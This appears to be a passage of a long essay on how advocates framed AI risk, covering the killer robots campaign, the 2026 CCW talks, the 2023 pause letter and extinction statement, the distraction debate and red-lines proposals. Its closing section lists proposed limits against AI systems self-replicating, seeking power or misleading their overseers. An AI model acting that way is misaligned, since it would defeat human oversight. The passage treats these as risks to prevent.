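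They describe two mechanisms. One is *hybridization*, in which the audience for a warning starts to issue its own warnings. Scientists, companies, UN officials and governments took up the cause in their own words, and the campaign lost control of the message. Thousands of AI researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that the weapons would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group. Company leaders wrote in 2017 about terrorists and hackers. Iraq warned of an arms race, the Czech Republic warned of a threat to civilians, and the Holy See objected that a weapon can never be a morally responsible subject. These concerns are compatible, but they suggest different treaties. A rule that keeps cheap drones away from terrorists would do little to stop an arms race between major powers.

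*Grafting* means attaching a new issue to an established one to borrow its force, as earlier campaigners against landmines did with the taboo against chemical weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that opponents of autonomous weapons grafted the issue onto both weapons of mass destruction and science fiction. The link to science fiction is unusual because films set no legal precedent.

The film *Slaughterbots* (2017) illustrates both mechanisms. It shows palm-sized drones with small explosive charges using facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, was the main organization behind it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised on it. The institute shared the campaign's goals but was not a member, so one of the most widely seen depictions of the weapons came from outside the coalition.

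*Slaughterbots* partly addressed the complaint about the Terminator by replacing the humanoid robot with a small, cheap machine made from existing components. But it moved the danger from the battlefield to the lecture hall and presented the drones as a means of mass killing. A viewer would probably want to keep such drones away from murderers. The diplomats in Geneva were discussing a different problem, which was how much control a soldier should have over a weapon in war.

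The best evidence for over-securitization is that governments have used the gap between the frightening image and real weapons. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as those designed to carry out their tasks "without any participation of an operator". Hardly any known weapon meets that description. The Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov has shown a gun module that reportedly finds targets and fires by itself, but a person switches it on. A UN panel described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya, as a lethal autonomous weapon, but its maker insists that a human stays in the loop. If the definition is extreme enough, a government can condemn killer robots and continue to develop both weapons.

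However, the landmine campaign did most of the things that Solovyeva and Hynek warn against and still won its treaty, which states signed after 14 months of negotiations. The campaign brought together more than a thousand organisations, UN agencies and Princess Diana, and it compared mines to weapons of mass destruction. According to Rosert and Sauer, it also presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary".

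Solovyeva and Hynek limit their claim to complex weapons that already feature in popular films, so they can reply that a mine, a simple object, falls outside it. But the complexity of those weapons, rather than the frightening image, might explain the lack of a treaty. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which campaigners opposed an equally complex weapon in sober language, and neither study includes one.

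### From a ban to "meaningful human control"

The campaign's language had begun to change before these criticisms appeared. The NGO Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which names a remedy, a condition to be preserved, rather than an object to be stopped, as "killer robots" does. Diplomats could now discuss what a person has to know and be able to do before a weapon fires, without having to decide which weapons count as autonomous.

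By 2020 most governments were at least paying lip service to the phrase, as Rosert and Sauer put it, including many that did not support a ban. They also found the concept "still quite fuzzy". A commander who approves a type of target hours before an attack and an operator who watches every strike both exercise some control, so governments can endorse the phrase even if they disagree about whether the commander's control is enough.

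The coalition's descriptions of itself show the change. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About us*, from about the end of 2019, describes the coalition as "working to ban fully autonomous weapons" and so retain meaningful human control. The later Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes the goal of the coalition, which now has more than 300 members, as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. The campaign still uses "ban" in appeals to the public. In November 2026 the website that carried Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* invited visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", while its summary of the campaign's policy called for law to ensure "human control over force". The founders had varied their wording by audience in much the same way.

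### Dignity and "digital dehumanisation"

The second change was in the reason given for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2021) called autonomous killing "the ultimate manifestation of digital dehumanisation" and urged states to prohibit all systems that use sensors to target people. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) gives the campaign's definition of digital dehumanisation: a process that reduces human beings to data points, which are then used as the basis for decisions or actions that harm them. Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023.

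The campaign also changed the treaty it wanted. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength* describes a proposal for states to prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans remain in control of them.

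This partly settles the old dispute over air defences such as the Patriot. They mainly target missiles and aircraft, so states could keep them under rules about supervision, and campaigners would no longer have to rely on the distinction between "automatic" and "autonomous" weapons.

The argument from dignity applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes, which is the kind of argument Rosert and Sauer had recommended. A weapon that correctly identifies an enemy soldier from sensor data has still treated a person as a pattern in the data. The campaign also argues that such weapons are vulnerable to algorithmic bias, but this argument has the same difficulty as earlier ones, because engineers might be able to reduce the flaw it depends on.

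The two academic critiques imply opposite views of this change. Rosert and Sauer consider dignity the most straightforward case against the weapons. But linking the weapons to harmful automated decisions in general looks very much like what Solovyeva and Hynek call grafting, and they warn that a campaign that takes on more issues tends to lose focus. The campaign's website now has separate pages on how killer robots relate to race, gender, youth and tech workers. The broader theme probably helps recruit organisations that have never worked on weapons, and it gives campaigners present-day examples of the harm. It is less useful to someone drafting a treaty article, who needs to know which weapons the article covers.

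Most recently, the campaign has extended its warnings to software that helps people choose targets. In November 2026 its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already in use on the battlefield. This makes it much harder to object that the weapons do not exist yet. But if a program recommends a target and an officer approves it, no robot has decided to kill anyone, at least under the definition Human Rights Watch used in 2012. Campaigners worry that the officer's approval may become a formality. The phrase "meaningful human control" describes that worry more directly than "killer robots", which covers it only when used loosely.

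### Later experiments on films, errors and dignity

The association with science fiction, which both critiques treat as a handicap, may be an advantage among the general public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) reports a survey of Americans in which people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. The link was strongest among the heaviest consumers of science fiction.

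This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust intelligent machines may choose to watch films in which they go wrong. Still, it suggests a reason why Carpenter's 2013 survey found so little difference between "killer robots" and more neutral wording. If years of films had already shaped people's attitudes, a description of a machine that picks its own targets could have brought those films to mind without the campaign's label. The Terminator could then help the campaign in national opinion polls, even though opponents in Geneva use it to mock the subject.

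Carpenter and Michael Horowitz disagreed in 2016 about how far opposition depends on circumstances, and later work returned to that question. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka used a survey experiment on a large sample of Americans to test three possible reasons for the public's objection: that the weapons would make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that automated killing is inherently undignified.

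In the 2024 experiment, attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought autonomous weapons were compared with human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose them. Horowitz had tested only the weapons' possible benefits, and the later experiment indicates that beliefs about their faults matter too.

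This result counts against the advice to lead with dignity. Rosert and Sauer had expected that argument to make the public "react viscerally", but Americans seem to respond more to the prospect of error, which is close to the campaign's original case about civilians. It also supports Rosert and Sauer's reason for abandoning that case. If people oppose these weapons because they believe machines make more mistakes than soldiers, a government with good test results can weaken their opposition. The campaign therefore has to choose between the argument about error, which moves more people now, and the argument about dignity, which better technology cannot refute. The experiment covered one country, and diplomats may weigh the two arguments differently from survey respondents.

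### San Francisco's reversal, 2022

People have also used the name for machines the campaign never meant it to cover. On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the city's police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies. The police had remote-controlled ground robots of the kind used to inspect bombs, and wanted permission to send one with an explosive charge against a violent suspect when lives were at risk. Journalists around the world called the robots "killer robots", and protesters carried signs with the phrase outside City Hall. A week later the board reversed its decision and barred lethal use for the time being.

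The name "killer robots" was widely used that week and made the policy embarrassing to defend, but we can't know how San Francisco would have reacted if reporters had written about "remotely operated explosive devices". Civil liberties groups were lobbying against the policy, three supervisors had opposed it from the start, and many residents distrusted the police. A plan for police to kill suspects with explosives carried by robots might have caused an outcry under any description. Reporters may also have chosen the name because the plan was already alarming, which would make the name partly a result of the controversy.

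An officer would have controlled these robots throughout, so the protests give some support to Horowitz's point that people may object to the weapon rather than to its autonomy. A treaty guaranteeing human control would not address that objection.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The obvious place to start them was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. Before the conference began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules.

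Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

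At about two in the morning, delegates considered a text under which they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The report, by the Associated Press, used "killer robots" in its headline and first sentence, as journalists had throughout the campaign, but the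 members argued over much drier wording, which determined the outcome.

Neither academic critique explains that outcome well. The campaign had adopted much of the advice about framing, including the emphasis on dignity and human control. Government support had also grown considerably since 2020, although the figures are not directly comparable because the 30 states counted then supported a ban, while the 2026 majority supported negotiations on a protocol. The reframing may have helped build that majority, or the spread of armed drones may have done more. Russia reportedly objected to any legal commitment, so its objections would have applied whatever the weapons were called.

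The consensus rule explains more, because it gives each of the convention's 128 members a veto, and ABC News reports that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop such weapons. Of the changes Rosert and Sauer proposed, only majority voting addresses this obstacle. They pointed out that consensus is a tradition in Geneva that the convention does not strictly require. But even if a majority adopted a protocol, Russia and the United States could refuse to join it.

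Løvold concludes that states will have to pursue binding rules outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997. Rosert and Sauer had advised against this in 2020 because too few governments supported a ban, none had taken the lead, and Western states had not allied with states in the Global South. By November 2026, European governments were sponsoring a proposal with Brazil, Mexico and Panama, and a majority was ready to negotiate. A treaty made outside the CCW would lack the main military powers at first, but the landmine treaty also began without Russia, China and the United States. It has almost completely halted the use, production and trade of the mines it covers.

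## "Pause" and "extinction": the 2023 statements and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That spring two non-profit organisations published warnings about AI in general, whereas earlier campaigners had concentrated on weapons. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Ten weeks later the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two texts won different supporters, but critics made much the same complaint about both, that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

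### Why the institute asked for a pause

The earlier text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

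"Pause" is a milder word than "ban" because it implies that work will start again. The drafters relied on that implication, writing that they did not want to halt AI development in general and ending with the hope of a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. They also named technologies on which society had "hit pause" before, including human cloning. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, used the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as its preferred precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments, worked out rules for them and then made huge progress.

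The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. They believed that the companies would like to stop but felt unable to while their competitors carried on. The institute could also answer the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It admitted that the governance work the letter also demanded would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would help to build the political will for it.

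The letter was less clear about what to pause than about how long to pause it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That rule is workable, but the letter didn't specify a threshold.

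The letter raised several possible consequences, asking whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace us with nonhuman minds, or take control of our civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction". Someone worried about unemployment could therefore sign alongside someone worried about the end of the species, provided that both wanted a pause. Some signatories were unsure even about that. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day but told Murray, who was writing for the university, that he doubted a real pause could be implemented. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. A few of the early ones were fakes, added maliciously after the text leaked on social media.

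### Why the Center for AI Safety wrote only one sentence

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". In a short preamble, the organisation explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who share it also know that the others hold it. Until then, a researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking eccentric.

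Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, gave the fullest account of the wording to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He had kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and about what to do. He thought a long list of possible measures would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks also thought the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

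The short text only partly explains how Hendrycks assembled the coalition. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled that the main difficulty was the order in which to ask people. He spent about a month on this, starting with those who would sign without seeing any friends on the list, then those who needed to see two or three, and then those who needed seven. He believed that emailing the same sentence to everyone at once would have failed completely.

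The sentence names no remedy, but its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests one. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks wrote that the world had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war and that AI required the same level of effort. He added that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Solovyeva and Hynek would call this grafting, since it attaches a new danger to two that governments already accept as their responsibility.

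Climate change is missing from the comparison. One commenter under the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* was surprised by the omission. Others approved of it because they thought that in the United States the left would have taken a mention of climate as a sign of not caring enough about it, while the right would have concluded that AI risk was equally fake. These were guesses, and the organisation did not give a reason. The post expressed the hope that the statement would bring extinction risk from AI further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

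The statement's brevity left journalists little to write about except extinction, which supporters valued highly. *AI #14*, a commentary from the same week, noted with satisfaction that CNN and the *New York Times* had focused on extinction, and that nobody laughed when the subject came up at the White House. The pause letter, by contrast, drew criticism from four of the researchers it cited: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their reaction supports Hendrycks's point about long menus, though it hardly suggests that they would have preferred a statement about extinction alone.

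### Who signed one text and not the other

The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had not signed the pause letter, and neither had Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, according to Communications of the ACM. Roose noted that the letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Elon Musk signed the letter but had not signed the statement when it came out, which puzzled readers of *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. Some suspected that the organisers had not asked him because he was too controversial or would have taken over the coverage.

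An obvious explanation for the executives' choice is that a pause would have stopped their own next models, whereas the statement required nothing of them. This is only an inference from who signed what. Altman had supported government licences for the makers of large models, so he was not opposed to all regulation. By naming only a consequence, the Center for AI Safety won the signatures of the people best placed to act on its warning, but it could not afterwards hold them to any particular action.

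The philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists pressed this point on the day the statement appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They wrote that if the signatories really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They suspected that most signatories thought the danger was further off, in which case it was hard to see why it should rank with a pandemic that was still going on. An executive could reply that if one company closed, its competitors would simply continue. The Future of Life Institute had described the same competitive pressure and concluded that everyone should stop together.

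### How Americans took the two messages in 2023

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had recently asked a similar question in three wordings and found support of 58–61% and opposition of 19–23%.

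Rethink Priorities thought its "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain the gap. In one wording, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, while Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed and briefly explained why others disagreed. This explanation is plausible, but one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of the opposing view and still found 60% support and 21% opposition. A counter-argument alone therefore seems to have reduced support for the pause very little. The sample may also account for part of the difference, because Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website for paid survey-takers, and adjusted the results to match the population. Only a wording experiment could separate the effect of the framing from that of the sample.

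Under every wording, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. Rethink Priorities found no difference in support by party, although Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of regulating AI through a federal agency.

Only 9% of these people thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Even if everyone in the second group favoured a pause, they would make up less than half of its supporters. Asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, fewer than picked any of the other four specific threats on the list. In April 2023, then, far more people supported a pause than thought extinction from AI likely, so the institute had probably been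 right to offer more than one reason for a pause.

How pollsters ask about extinction greatly affects the answers. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% answered only a little or not at all. The two results are compatible, because a person can tell a pollster they are concerned about a frightening possibility but rarely think about it otherwise. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with believing it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that job losses may be easier to imagine than extinction.

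After the extinction statement appeared, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it asked a new group of about 1,100 people to respond to the statement and explain their answers, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common explanation, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Roughly 9% said that humans would keep control of AI, and a similar share mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, the reaction that disarmament groups had feared when they initially avoided the subject of killer robots.

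The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war seems to have provoked some of this disagreement. Many respondents objected that AI was less serious than either, and they often cited climate change, which the statement had left out, as more pressing. These respondents disagreed with how the statement ranked AI, but might still have supported action on it. Respondents younger than the median age mentioned other priorities more often than older ones (43% against 28%). But the sample was not nationally representative, and the researchers had not planned the age comparison. They also warned that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing.

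All these figures describe opinion in 2023, when most Americans were new to the subject. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views in September 2026, and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

### The charge of distraction

Before the extinction statement, critics had already objected that warnings like these distract people from present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in mid-May that it was important to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

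The most detailed version of this charge, made against the pause letter, was AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. In it, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan matched each speculative harm in the letter's rhetorical questions with a present one. The drafters feared floods of machine-made propaganda, but careless use of AI was already misleading people. The news site CNET, for example, had published 77 articles drafted by an automated tool and later found errors in 41. In response to the fear that AI would end all jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to companies that were using artists' work without payment and hiring people for less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text. The letter also raised the loss of control of civilisation, while attackers could already extract confidential information from chatbots. Kapoor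 and Narayanan argued that a pause on new models would do nothing about those in use, and that science-fiction worries had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks".

Other critics were most concerned with who was to blame. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don’t have". In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, she and her co-authors insisted that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The phrase "extinction from AI" leaves out those people and corporations. Lazar and colleagues similarly argued that a "rogue human" with an AI system would become dangerous much earlier than a rogue AI. They also noted that industry leaders were proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position.

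Bender went further, treating the distraction as deliberate. In a tweet quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), she said that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to draw attention from their own practices, including data theft and heavy energy use. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna later argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that corporate laboratories put out research that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The article's print title was "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which suits technology firms, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

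Both organisations denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms that concerned it, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. Hendrycks's press release also called for action on harms people were already feeling. Some outsiders agreed. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that a working group including Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, held that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserved urgent attention.

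Most of the critics could accept that both kinds of risk deserve some attention. They claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that causal claim has several steps, any of which might be wrong. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses them in turn. Talk of extinction may have increased hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry about extinction. More investment need not reduce attention to present harms either, since companies showed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. In the paper's account, the charge is more plausible for executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. They could well distract from current harms, but it is unclear whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

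### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

If extinction talk distracts the public, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, looked for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 participants and reported no consistent sign of it (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

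Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. Each of these groups read five headlines with short introductory texts, while the control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

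The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure *capability*. They later suspected that it mixed up two judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment used all three measures.

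The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also adjusted the P-values for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
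| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
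| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative effects in the seven rows on immediate risks, but six of the seven are positive. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as significantly more capable of causing immediate harm, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

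The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Perhaps biased software seems less serious to people who have just read about extinction.

The third experiment, with more participants, did not reproduce the drop. Its 95% interval, calculated from the P-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one among those participants. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all of them rated one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas the Americans in the third rated every statement. Extinction headlines do not appear to generally reduce concern about present harms, though a small effect on how serious those harms seem remains possible in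 some settings.

People were also more worried about immediate risks to begin with. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely, but rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Extinction headlines did not change that order. However, people gave these ratings after only a handful of headlines, so the ratings are weak evidence of what months of repeated coverage would do. Later message tests took up the separate question of whether such messages move anyone to act.

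### Newspapers, budgets and parliaments

Bender's tweet about a monster is partly a claim about what the public notices, and Hoes and Gilardi's results count against that claim. Most other critics were writing about institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan referred to resources, Hanna and Bender to regulators, and *Nature* to who gets to lead the debate.

A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but institutions have to choose between issues because a newspaper has one front page, a research funder has a fixed budget, and a parliament has limited time for debate. The experiments could not reproduce this competition because they added extinction headlines to what people read and took nothing away. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the Zurich results as evidence against a simple distraction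 effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The British House of Lords concluded that fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but that governments moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings approved of the shift because it thought resources were limited and most should go to urgent risks.

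The Paris summit suggests that extinction's place on the diplomatic agenda was not secure. It does not show whether present harms received less attention while extinction was on the agenda, or more once it was off. To find out, researchers would have to compare the coverage, money or legislative time that present harms received with what they would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. A count before and after May 2023 would not be enough, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk at the same time. Attention to present harms could have risen, but by less than it would have without the warnings.

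## "Red lines": a shared phrase with the limits left open, 2020–2026

Some people who disagreed about the extinction statement have since signed the same demand. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement, supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and so does Kate Crawford, a scholar known for work on AI's harms to workers and the environment. Other supporters include PauseAI, which wants to stop companies such as OpenAI from training more powerful models, and OpenAI's own chief scientist. The appeal asks governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross, but leaves governments and experts to decide what they are. Earlier users of the phrase "red lines" had been much more specific.

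### Surveillance bans and the EU's AI Act

In 2020 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and its allies started Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against face recognition and other biometric surveillance in public places. In January 2021 EDRi and dozens of other organisations asked the European Commission, which was preparing a general law on AI, to include red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and certain uses of AI at borders.

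These groups used "red line" to mean a legal ban on a named use of AI, whatever safeguards came with it. San Francisco had set an example in 2019 by banning its city departments from obtaining or using face recognition, and several other US cities had followed. In a report on such campaigns, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) identifies three usual arguments for a ban: the technology makes mistakes, it violates human rights in ways that no safeguard can repair, and it gives institutions too much power over individuals. ARTICLE 19 advises against relying on the first alone because accuracy will improve. One campaigner said that face surveillance "is dangerous when it works and when it doesn't". Rosert and Sauer gave opponents of autonomous weapons much the same advice.

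In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban several kinds of public biometric surveillance, but the final Act was much weaker. Police may still use live face recognition in public to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. ARTICLE 19 blames lobbying by large technology companies and start-ups, but that is probably only part of the explanation, since many member governments wanted the technology for their own police.

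Campaigners disagree on whether the Act contains red lines. ARTICLE 19 concluded that even the most robust and best-coordinated advocacy had failed to secure them, while the Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the Act's list of prohibited uses as proof that red lines on AI already exist. The Act does prohibit some things outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. But the Global Call defines a red line as a prohibition that holds "under any circumstances", and the rule on live face recognition does not meet that definition.

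### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed five limits. No AI system should:

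- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other four lines.

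None of the five was on EDRi's list. The European campaigners wanted to restrict what police forces, border agencies and companies do with AI, while the scientists were mostly concerned with what an AI system might do by itself or enable a malicious user to do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post that supporters of the Global Call published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2025, calls these "uses" and "behaviours". A ban on a use applies to whoever deploys the system, while a ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that won't behave that way even when a user tells it to.

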